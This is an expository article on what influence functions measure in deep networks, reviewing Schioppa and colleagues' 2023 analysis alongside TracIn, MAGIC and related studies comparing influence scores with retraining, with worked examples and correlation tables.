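# What influence functions measure in deep networks: the analysis of Schioppa and colleagues (2023)

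## What influence functions compute and why they failed the retraining test

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find the data points that most affected a fitted regression line, and it spread through machine learning after 2017 as a way to trace a prediction back to the training data. In neural networks, the estimates often differ from the results of retraining the model. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues set out to explain this difference in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023).

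Training adjusts a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Suppose an image classifier mislabels a photograph, and its developer wants to know which training images led to the error. The direct test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to delete one image, train again and compare the loss on the photograph before and after. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this method to the "case deletion diagnostics" of the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, and note that scoring all n examples takes n + 1 training runs. In practice it takes more, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so even two runs on identical data differ. Halving the error of a score takes about four times as many runs. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026),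 in *Under the Influence*, note that even one retraining per example is infeasible for language models, though they still give the leave-one-out effect as the target of influence functions.

### Re-weighting instead of deleting

The way round the cost is to study a tiny change of weight in place of a deletion. Write L(θ) for the training loss at parameters θ, and l_x(θ) for the loss on one training example x. The perturbed loss is

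L(θ) + ε·l_x(θ)

With ε = 0, the perturbed loss is the original loss. A positive ε gives x more weight, and a negative ε gives it less. If L is an average over n examples, x already has weight 1/n, so ε = −1/n removes it. Training on the perturbed loss produces parameters θ_ε. The response, written dθ/dε, is the derivative of θ_ε with respect to ε at ε = 0. It is the speed and direction in which the parameters start to move as x gains weight.

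Getting from there to a test example z takes one more ingredient, the gradient. The gradient of a loss, ∇l, is its list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter goes up a little. The estimate then has two steps. Multiply the response by ε to get a predicted shift of the parameters. Multiply that shift by the gradient of the loss on z, parameter by parameter, and add up the results:

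l_z(θ_ε) − l_z(θ_0) ≈ ε·(dθ/dε)·∇l_z(θ_0)

Both steps are linear approximations, which are accurate for small changes. Schioppa and colleagues point out that influence methods share this approximation and differ only in how they find the response.

The classical way to find it needs the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Where the gradient holds slopes, the Hessian holds the rates at which the slopes themselves change, which is to say the curvature. A narrow valley has high curvature across it and a plain has almost none. At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, and after a small change in ε it must be zero again at the new bottom, so ∇L(θ_ε) + ε·∇l_x(θ_ε) = 0. Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives H·(dθ/dε) + ∇l_x = 0, and hence

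dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇l_x(θ_0)

The gradient ∇l_x points in the direction that raises the loss on x fastest. The minus sign reverses it, since extra weight on x should lower that loss. The inverse Hessian rescales the move, making it long in directions where the training loss is flat and short where it curves steeply, because a move there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. When they left it out of the calculation for a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training 7 appeared helpful for recognising a test 7, whereas many appeared harmful when it was included.

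Substituting the response into the two-step estimate and dropping the factor ε gives the influence score of x on z, −∇l_z·H⁻¹∇l_x. In the convention used by *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a positive score means that more weight on x raises the test loss. Other papers flip the sign, so it helps to check the convention before reading a list of "most influential" examples.

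### Four points and a mean

A model with a single parameter, θ, illustrates the formula. The training points are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model outputs θ for all of them, and the loss is the average of ½(θ − x)². The loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so leave-one-out retraining shifts θ by −2.

The formula uses the gradient of the loss on the point 10, which at θ = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian, which is 1 because ½(θ − x)² has second derivative 1 for every point. The response is therefore 6, and with ε = −1/4 the formula predicts a shift of −1.5, from 4 to 2.5.

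The formula gets the direction right because the slope of −6 means that raising θ lowers the loss on the 10, so taking weight off the 10 must lower θ. It gets the size wrong because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, a quarter of which came from the deleted point. The remaining three points contribute only ¾, and −1.5 divided by ¾ is −2, the true answer. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, show that a step with the Hessian recomputed after the removal is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. This correction requires a new matrix inversion for every deletion, which the classical formula avoids.

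The exact solution, θ_ε = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), shows the same gap. The formula uses the tangent to this curve at zero, 4 + 6ε, which differs noticeably from the curve at ε = −1/4. With n points, the predicted shift is (n − 1)/n of the real one, so it is too small by a quarter with the four points here and by a tenth of a percent with a thousand.

The second step adds its own error. On a test point with the value 1, the loss at θ = 4 is 4.5 and its slope is 3, so the estimated change is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The real change is −4. The estimate is too large in magnitude, even though the estimated parameter shift was too small, because the slope flattens as the loss falls.

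### TracIn and the plain gradient product

The classical formula uses only the end point of training, while TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), uses the whole course of training. In its ideal form, each training step uses one example. The influence of a training example x on a test example z is the total amount by which the loss on z fell during the steps on x. Summed over all the training examples, these scores equal the total drop in the loss on z from the start of training to the end.

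Recording every step is impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

TracIn(x, z) = Σ_i η_i·∇l_x(θ_i)·∇l_z(θ_i)

Here θ_i are the parameters at checkpoint i, and η_i is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps at that stage. The product comes from the same linear approximation as before. A small step on x shifts the parameters by −η∇l_x, and multiplying that shift by ∇l_z gives the change in the loss on z. A positive score means that training on x lowered the loss on z. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. If z carries the label that the model predicts, training on proponents strengthens the prediction and training on opponents weakens it.

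Many users keep only the last checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to a product of two gradients. This replaces the response −H⁻¹∇l_x with −∇l_x, as if the loss had the same curvature in every direction. It makes no difference for the four points above, where the Hessian is 1. In a neural network, the curvature is very uneven, and the two methods can rank the data differently. The shortcut takes so little computation that Sindlinger and colleagues still include a version of it among the three methods they test on language models.

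TracIn was not designed to reproduce leave-one-out retraining. If a dataset contains two copies of an image, deleting one may change nothing even if deleting both would matter, and TracIn can give credit to both. Its inventors tested it on finding wrong labels. They corrupted a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ranked the training images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, against less than half for influence functions that used only the network's last layer. This is good evidence that TracIn is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment didn't test whether a score predicts the effect of deleting an image.

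### From linear models to deep networks

The Hessian was the main obstacle to using the classical formula in deep learning. For p parameters it has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and used these to solve for H⁻¹∇l_z iteratively.

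Influence functions did very well on linear models. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. Koh and colleagues later deleted whole groups, up to a quarter of the training data, from logistic regressions on five datasets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted effects were mostly too small, as they are for the mean of four points.

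The evidence for neural networks was thinner. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST. Their retraining was also short, continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps after each deletion, compared with 500,000 steps of original training. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call this a warm start, as opposed to a cold start from new random parameters. Both lead to the same parameters when the loss has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss has many, so the choice of start affects the result.

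Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the first broad test, also from a warm start. They began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers, and a network with one hidden layer of five units, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.508, so the estimates could be wrong even with an exact Hessian. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

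For larger networks they took two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images, for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, roughly from shallow to deep:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
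|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little. Weight decay did not help everywhere; on CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet18 scored 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it. Still, the correlations clearly declined overall. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, they were below 0.15 for two test images. As a control, Basu and colleagues also trained the ImageNet model for two more epochs (passes through the data) with nothing deleted. The loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, a change that can easily hide the effect of deleting one training image.

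Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, disputed part of this. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. But they too saw the correlation fall sharply as networks grew on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suspected that the retraining procedure was the cause. In their MNIST network, the test loss jumped abruptly during retraining, a sign that the parameters had left the minimum around which the formula is valid.

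The retraining test is also flawed, because its results can depend heavily on the random initial parameters. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks on two-class handwriting tasks with at most about a thousand training images, then changed only the random initial parameters and compared the scores from the two runs. Between runs, leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on a set of handwritten letters. Influence functions did no better, at 0.023 and 0.000, while TracIn with checkpoints reached 0.782 and 0.791. Both tasks are easy, so deleting one image probably has much less effect than the randomness of training.

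Schioppa and colleagues cite this study, along with that of Basu and colleagues, as evidence that influence scores fail to match retraining, but it actually measures the agreement between runs. Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate, since the most stable methods in the comparison were among the worst at finding deliberately poisoned training data. The result does undermine the use of leave-one-out retraining as a fixed fact about an example, because a score that matched one run perfectly would not match the next.

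Bae and colleagues confirmed that influence scores match the results of retraining closely for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks, and proposed that the scores instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function. Schioppa and colleagues also asked what the scores predict if not the result of retraining, for both the Hessian formula and TracIn. After examining five assumptions behind these methods, they concluded that influence functions can at most predict what happens when the existing model trains further on the perturbed loss for a limited number of steps.

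## How a small change in the loss spreads through training

Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions, which concern the convexity of the loss, the inverse Hessian, the path of training, the adding up of training steps, and the linear expansion in ε. They found ways to drop or repair the first four, and concluded that the linear expansion is what limits the predictions.

### Convexity and the inverse Hessian

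The classical formula treats the trained parameters θ_ε as a function of ε, so each ε must lead to exactly one θ_ε. Statisticians guaranteed this by assuming a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and training often ends near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some directions.

Theorem 1 replaces convexity with a local condition, that the Hessian at the trained parameters θ_0 is invertible, meaning that no direction has exactly zero curvature. If this holds, then for every small enough ε there is exactly one point near θ_0 where the gradient of the perturbed loss equals the original gradient at θ_0. The proof uses the implicit function theorem. If a set of smooth equations has as many unknowns as equations and its matrix of derivatives is invertible, then after a small change to the equations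 there is still a solution close to the original one. Here the unknowns are the parameters and the matrix is the Hessian.

If θ_0 is a stationary point (a point with zero gradient), the nearby point is a stationary point of the perturbed loss. If θ_0 is also a strict local minimum, so is the nearby point. As ε changes, this point moves at the rate −H⁻¹∇l_x, as in the classical formula. Convexity is therefore not needed, at least to show that the formula describes a real point.

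The theorem's second assumption is that the Hessian is invertible. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature along one direction, its eigenvector. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. Most eigenvalues are close to zero in a neural network, and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies that component by 10,000, along with any numerical error in it. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue. In the ResNet (an image classifier) that Schioppa and colleagues trained, this constant was of the order of 10⁻⁴, but the most negative eigenvalue was about −5. Making every eigenvalue positive would take a constant some 50,000 times larger, which would obscure most of the real curvature.

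Schioppa and colleagues recommend keeping only the directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues and holding the parameters fixed along the rest. The Arnoldi iteration, which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, finds these directions approximately. They kept 32 directions in their experiments on correcting errors. This makes the scores stable, but the scores measure something slightly different, since real training can also move the parameters along flat directions.

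The influence scores also depend on the solver used to compute H⁻¹∇l. The conjugate gradient method, a common choice, requires all eigenvalues of H to be positive. When Schioppa and colleagues used it, the scores had no correlation with measured loss changes in any of their experiments. They switched to the conjugate residual method, which does not require this, and warn that numerical errors from the wrong solver can make influence functions look useless.

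### The path of training

Theorem 1 shows that a nearby stationary point exists, but training on the perturbed loss may never reach it. The third assumption is that it does. TracIn avoids this assumption by following the training path, but introduces a fourth, that the effects of separate steps simply add up. Suppose x gets extra weight only at step 10 of 100. TracIn counts only the gradient product at step 10. But the extra weight also slightly changes the parameters at step 11, which changes the gradient there, and so on to the end of training.

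To account for this, Schioppa and colleagues differentiated the training procedure itself. They assumed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. Write L_t for the loss on batch t and θ_t(ε) for the parameters after t steps on the perturbed loss. Then

θ_{t+1}(ε) = θ_t(ε) − η_t·[∇L_t(θ_t(ε)) + ε·∇l_x(θ_t(ε))]

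Let r_t be the response after t steps, the derivative of θ_t(ε) at ε = 0. Differentiating the update gives

r_{t+1} = r_t − η_t·H_t·r_t − η_t·∇l_x(θ_t)

where H_t is the Hessian of the batch loss. Both runs start from the same parameters, so r_0 = 0, and adding up all T steps gives Theorem 2:

r_T = −Σ η_t·∇l_x(θ_t) − Σ η_t·H_t·r_t

The first sum is TracIn's. The second, which TracIn omits, contains the changes that earlier shifts of the parameters cause in later gradients.

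To measure the effect of what TracIn omits, Schioppa and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with extra weight ε on 16 training examples and compared the actual parameter shift with each formula's prediction. TracIn had a larger error than the full formula for every ε except the smallest, 10⁻⁴. This exception is odd, because the advantage of a correct derivative should grow as ε shrinks. Rounding error may explain it, since the shifts are tiny at that ε.

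The omission is a mistake only if the score is meant to predict the effect of re-weighting, which was not TracIn's original purpose. In a small MNIST network, the gradient products of Garima and colleagues correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at individual steps.

Theorem 2 also had a precedent in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019), which defined influence by comparing two runs with the same starting parameters and batches, except that one example is missing from the second run. Hara and colleagues too differentiated through SGD. In their formula, the effect of a step on x is multiplied by (I − η_s·H_s) for every later step s, where I is the identity matrix. Expanding the recursion for r_t gives the same product. Schioppa and colleagues do not cite this work, although Garima and colleagues had discussed it.

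### One parameter, three curvatures

A model with one parameter shows how much the Hessian term can matter. Let the gradient of l_x be constant at g = 1, let the curvature h also be constant, and set the learning rate η to 0.1. The response starts at zero and follows

r(t+1) = (1 − ηh)·r(t) − ηg

Each step multiplies the response so far by 1 − 0.1h, then subtracts 0.1 because of the extra weight on x. TracIn keeps only the subtraction.

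| | h = 2 | h = 0 | h = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier per step | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Response after 10 steps | −0.45 | −1 | −2.6 |
| Response after 50 steps | −0.50 | −5 | −4,550 |
| TracIn after 50 steps | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Classical formula, −g/h | −0.5 | undefined | +0.5 |

With h = 2, the parameter is at a minimum of the loss. The response settles at −0.5, the classical answer, while TracIn's estimate is ten times too large and keeps growing.

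With h = −2, the parameter is at a maximum of the loss, and training amplifies any small push. TracIn's estimate is now far too small, and the classical formula has the wrong sign. The classical formula correctly gives the movement of the stationary point in Theorem 1, but that point is the maximum. It shifts by +0.5ε, while training moves the parameter in the opposite direction.

### The exponential bound

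The fifth assumption is that θ_ε moves in proportion to ε, so that a single derivative describes the change. Schioppa and colleagues examined it by asking how far apart a run on the original loss and a run on the perturbed loss can drift. Their Theorem 3 applies to two SGD runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches. The parameters must stay in a bounded region, in which the perturbation alters any gradient by at most Cε. The batch losses and their gradients must also be A-Lipschitz there, which means that moving the parameters by some distance changes them by at most A times that distance. After T steps,

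‖θ_ε,T − θ_0,T‖ ≤ C·ε·S·(1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the integrated learning rate, the sum of the learning rates over all the steps.

The exponential comes from compounding. At each step, the perturbation can widen the gap between the runs by up to η·C·ε. The existing gap also makes their gradients differ by up to A times the size of the gap, so the gap can grow by a factor of up to 1 + ηA. The product of these factors over all steps is at most e^(AS), and the final bound uses the looser exponent 2AS. Fifty steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give the same bound as 500 steps at 0.01, because S is 5 in both cases.

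This bound is a worst case. For the one-parameter model after 50 steps, with C = 1 and A = 2, it is about 2.4 billion times ε. It is the same for h = 2 and h = −2 because A limits only the magnitude of the curvature. The actual gap is 0.5ε for h = 2 and 4,550ε for h = −2. Positive curvature pulls the two runs back together, which the bound does not take into account. Measurements are needed to show that training runs of real networks diverge exponentially, and Schioppa and colleagues made such measurements too.

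Even then, a linear prediction can be exact when the gap is large. With h = −2, the response reaches −4,550, but the prediction θ_ε − θ_0 ≈ ε·r is exact for every ε because the curvature never changes. If the curvature changes, the prediction can be inaccurate. For example, the loss −θ² + ½θ⁴ has a curvature of −2 at θ = 0 but minima at θ = −1 and θ = 1. Starting from zero with ε = 0.001, the linear prediction for θ after 50 steps is −4.55, while the actual value is about −0.99, close to the minimum at −1. With ε equal to one millionth, the prediction is almost perfect. The derivative is correct in both cases, but because the response grows so rapidly, it is useful only for a very narrow range of ε.

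Hara and colleagues had bounded this error directly. Without convexity, their bound also grows exponentially with the integrated learning rate, but it includes a factor for how fast the Hessian changes, so it is zero when the Hessian is constant. For strongly convex losses, where the curvature is positive in every direction, their bound shrinks as training continues.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, derived a bound for non-convex losses that does not grow with the number of steps T if the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√T. Their other assumptions must exclude cases like the hilltop example above, where the linear prediction grows without limit even at these learning rates.

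### Retraining predicted with an exact derivative

An influence score can therefore fail because the method computes the wrong derivative, as TracIn and the classical formula can. Even with the right derivative, the score may fail because the change in the data is too large for a linear prediction. Most of the failed retraining tests used formulas that ignore the training path, so those tests could not show which error caused the failure.

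*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removed the first error, and its results are the strongest evidence that influence estimates are not always limited to short stretches of further training. The method starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each step it recovers the parameters and the batch, computes how the weight of each example in the batch affected the test loss, and then computes how sensitive that loss is to the earlier parameters. Adding up an example's effects over all steps gives the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to that example's weight. Hara and colleagues had also worked backwards, but MAGIC handles optimisers other than SGD and saves only a few intermediate states, recomputing the others when needed.

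Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than guessing on the second. These results show that retraining is a fair test of influence methods for at least some models, if the derivative is exact, although Schioppa and colleagues had called it incorrect to evaluate the methods this way.

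Success depends on several conditions, including that training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need modification. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

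Both runs must also use the same random seed and data order, so MAGIC predicts how one specific run would have turned out with different data. Averaging over many seeds gives the expected effect for a new run but takes correspondingly more compute. The removals must be small too, and the correlations fell as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the removed share from 1% to 20%.

Explaining many predictions with this method takes a lot of computation, because each test example requires three to five times as much as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of backward passes by using a weighted mixture of the gradients of many test examples in each pass. Their two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, choose the mixtures used to estimate all the individual scores. On ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters,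 both algorithms performed better than the alternatives they tried with the same number of passes.

### Where the derivative or the expansion fails

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied both errors together. Most formulas that follow the training path assume SGD, but most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter using running averages of its past gradients. Schioppa and colleagues only sketched how their theorems would change for such optimisers. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared its scores with the real effect of leaving one example out of one training step. These are the rank correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates that they tried:

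| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helps in every row, and so does a lower learning rate, which reduces the error of the linear expansion at each step. In further tests on MNIST, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few training steps remained, even at the highest learning rate, but errors accumulated when more steps followed. Deng and colleagues built on a method that replaces the Hessian with an approximation with no negative eigenvalues, so some of the remaining error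 may come from that approximation and not from the expansion.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, they differentiated through the whole run of 30,518 steps. The sensitivity that the method carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, much slower than the 20% per step on the hilltop. But even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the sensitivity removed the overflow, but the correlations with retraining were only 0.217 and 0.168 for two seeds, and 12 removals per seed were too few to distinguish these from chance. Clipped scores are no longer the exact derivative, so we can't tell from this failure whether the linear expansion would have held.

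Results over short stretches are more informative. With 256 blocks of text per step, the correlation for the same model was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. In a model with 152 million parameters, the median correlations over four stretches of 100 steps were between 0.86 and 0.99. A plain product of gradients at the starting checkpoint did little better than chance on the removals where Lee and colleagues compared it with MAGIC. These results support Schioppa and colleagues' view that the length of training matters, but predicting well over even 100 steps required more than their least compute-intensive formula.

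The scores depend not only on the number of steps but also on a small damping constant in the smooth version of AdamW. In the 86-million-parameter model, setting this constant to zero produced infinite or undefined scores, and setting it to 10⁻⁶ gave a correlation of 0.96. At 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic. Batches of 512 blocks gave correlations of 0.97–0.99 and batches of 64 gave 0.08, although the smaller batches also meant more steps. Lee and colleagues concluded that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. Changing the seed, batch size or optimiser also produced almost unrelated rankings of the same blocks, with correlations of at most 0.09.

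One way to keep the method usable is to differentiate through shorter stretches of training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) describes a method for choosing training data that splits a run into segments and computes the derivative through each segment separately. This is one of several changes that extend the approach to larger models and datasets.

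## How long the predictions hold and what they can be used for

Theorem 3 gives only an upper limit on how far apart two training runs can drift, so Schioppa and colleagues measured how fast runs of real networks separate. They then measured how long influence scores keep predicting changes in loss and tested whether that is long enough to correct a model's mistakes.

### Two runs from one checkpoint

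Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative) and trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10. From a checkpoint partway through training, they continued training each model twice, once on the original loss and once with extra weight ε on a batch of 16 training examples at every step. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random number generators, so they differed only in the extra weight.

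Schioppa and colleagues plotted the parameter divergence against the integrated learning rate, using a logarithmic scale for the divergence so that exponential growth would appear as a straight line. The divergence rose steeply at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, a straight line fitted the data well, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.9 for every ε. The slopes were between 30 and 130, so at BERT's learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the divergence doubled about every 530 to 2,300 steps.

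The slope also depended on ε, which is a more serious problem for influence functions than the exponential growth. If the distance were proportional to ε, as the linear expansion assumes, doubling ε would double the distance at every step, and the lines for different ε would be parallel. But the experiment doesn't confirm the numerical bound, because Schioppa and colleagues fitted the slopes to the data without measuring the constant A separately, and they trained BERT with the Adam optimiser, while the theorem covers only SGD.

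In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a small ResNet during training on CIFAR-10, slightly changed the parameters of one copy, and then trained both copies identically. Unlike in the experiment by Schioppa and colleagues, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because Schioppa and colleagues perturbed the loss at every step, while Kwok and colleagues perturbed the parameters once and used a learning rate that fell over time.

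At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them. The same kind of small change had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar contrast between early and late perturbations. But more training does not always make a model more stable. On two of five language tasks, fine-tuning was least stable from the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training. The number of steps for which a prediction holds therefore depends on the model, the task and the checkpoint.

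### The fading of influence

To test the influence scores, Schioppa and colleagues fixed a checkpoint, picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and computed the score of each of the 512 pairs. For each training example, they then continued training from the checkpoint with one hundredth of that example's loss subtracted from the training loss at every step. They compared the loss on each test example with its value at the same step of an unmodified run. R(t) is the correlation between the 512 scores and the 512 measured differences after t steps. They repeated the procedure with new examples, 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet.

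If the scores were perfect, R(t) would stay near 1. For BERT, it was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and hovered around zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at about 0.3 with TracIn and took longer to reach zero. R(t) also faded for T5, another language model, on SST-2 and for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The vision transformer's peak was high, like BERT's, so Schioppa and colleagues suspected that the ResNet's low peak was due to its architecture.

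Schioppa and colleagues also varied the method, and found that influence faded more slowly when they fine-tuned BERT with SGD. Starting from a later checkpoint or using three checkpoints for TracIn made no real difference. Adjusting the gradients for Adam's scaling of the steps made the predictions worse. They computed all the Hessian-based scores with the conjugate residual method because conjugate gradient had failed.

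The predictions probably faded faster because the perturbation was large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each has a weight of 1/50,000 in the average loss. Subtracting 1/100 of an image's loss at every step is about 500 times as strong as deleting the image, and it trains the model to do badly on that image. Since a linear expansion is more accurate for smaller changes, the predicted effect of a real deletion might hold for longer.

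Schioppa and colleagues attribute the fading to parameter divergence, but their experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler cause. They computed the scores once, at the starting checkpoint, and compared them with the loss changes at every later step. The true response changes during training, so these scores would become outdated even if the linear expansion were exact.

A model with two parameters shows this. Its training loss is quadratic, with a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradients of the training examples vary independently and equally in the two directions, and the test loss has the same constant slope in both. After one step, extra weight on an example has moved both parameters equally far for the same gradient, so the plain gradient product predicts the effects perfectly. The movement then stops in the steep direction,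 because the curvature pulls the parameter back as fast as the extra weight pushes it. It continues in the flat direction, and after 100 steps it is about 95 times as large as in the steep direction for the same gradient. By then the correlation between the gradient product and the true effects has dropped from 1 to 0.71, though the expansion in ε is exact throughout. The Hessian formula's correlation with the true effects rises from 0.71 after one step to more than 0.99 after ten.

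Both causes probably contribute in a real network. MAGIC's exact derivatives predicted the results of complete retraining for some models, so out-of-date scores must account for some of the fading.

All the runs in this experiment continued from a checkpoint. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence scores cannot predict the results of retraining from scratch, but they inferred this from the way the predictions faded and did not test it.

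### Further training as the standard

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar position from a practical problem. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither the training code nor the checkpoints, so they can't find out how much an example contributed during training. They can still find out how sensitive the finished model is to the example by training it further with and without that example and comparing the results. Wei and colleagues proposed this comparison as the standard for judging influence methods, after subtracting the change that further training causes anyway and averaging over 100 random orders of the data.

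They removed an example by subtracting 1/n of its loss at every step, where n is the number of training examples, so the perturbation was the size of a real deletion. They tested eight methods on small networks for four tabular datasets, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and BERT on SST-2. For each test example, they took 50 or 100 random training examples and computed the cosine similarity between their scores and their measured effects, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

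On the tabular data, the gradient product was among the most accurate methods at the start and became less accurate as training continued. Two methods that use the Hessian, conjugate gradient and LiSSA, stayed about as accurate or improved, but never matched the gradient product's best results. Conjugate gradient worked here because Wei and colleagues used an approximate Hessian without negative eigenvalues. The two-parameter model shows a similar pattern, except that its Hessian formula ends up almost perfect.

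Similarities were much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, almost all the measured effects were close to zero, so there was little for a method to predict. The same two training sentences, "a fresh infusion" and "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", had the most influence on nearly every test sentence.

Wei and colleagues ran the test that Schioppa and colleagues had left out. On two of the tabular datasets, they retrained from scratch without each example and found that the influence scores had almost no relation to the results. This supports the 2023 claim that influence scores describe further training better than retraining. The claim that influence fades needs qualifying, because scores from the steadier Hessian-based methods did not fade when the further training used SGD, although with Adam they peaked and declined on two datasets. The low similarities for images and text also show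 that keeping the further training short does not guarantee good predictions.

Averaging over random orders helped every method, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. Some of the mismatch in a single run is therefore noise. This leaves open whether more averaging could make leave-one-out retraining work too.

### Averaging over hundreds of runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, answered that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They treat a training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing one example shifts this distribution slightly. Comparing one run with the example to one run without it can't reveal the shift, because the random difference between the two models is much larger.

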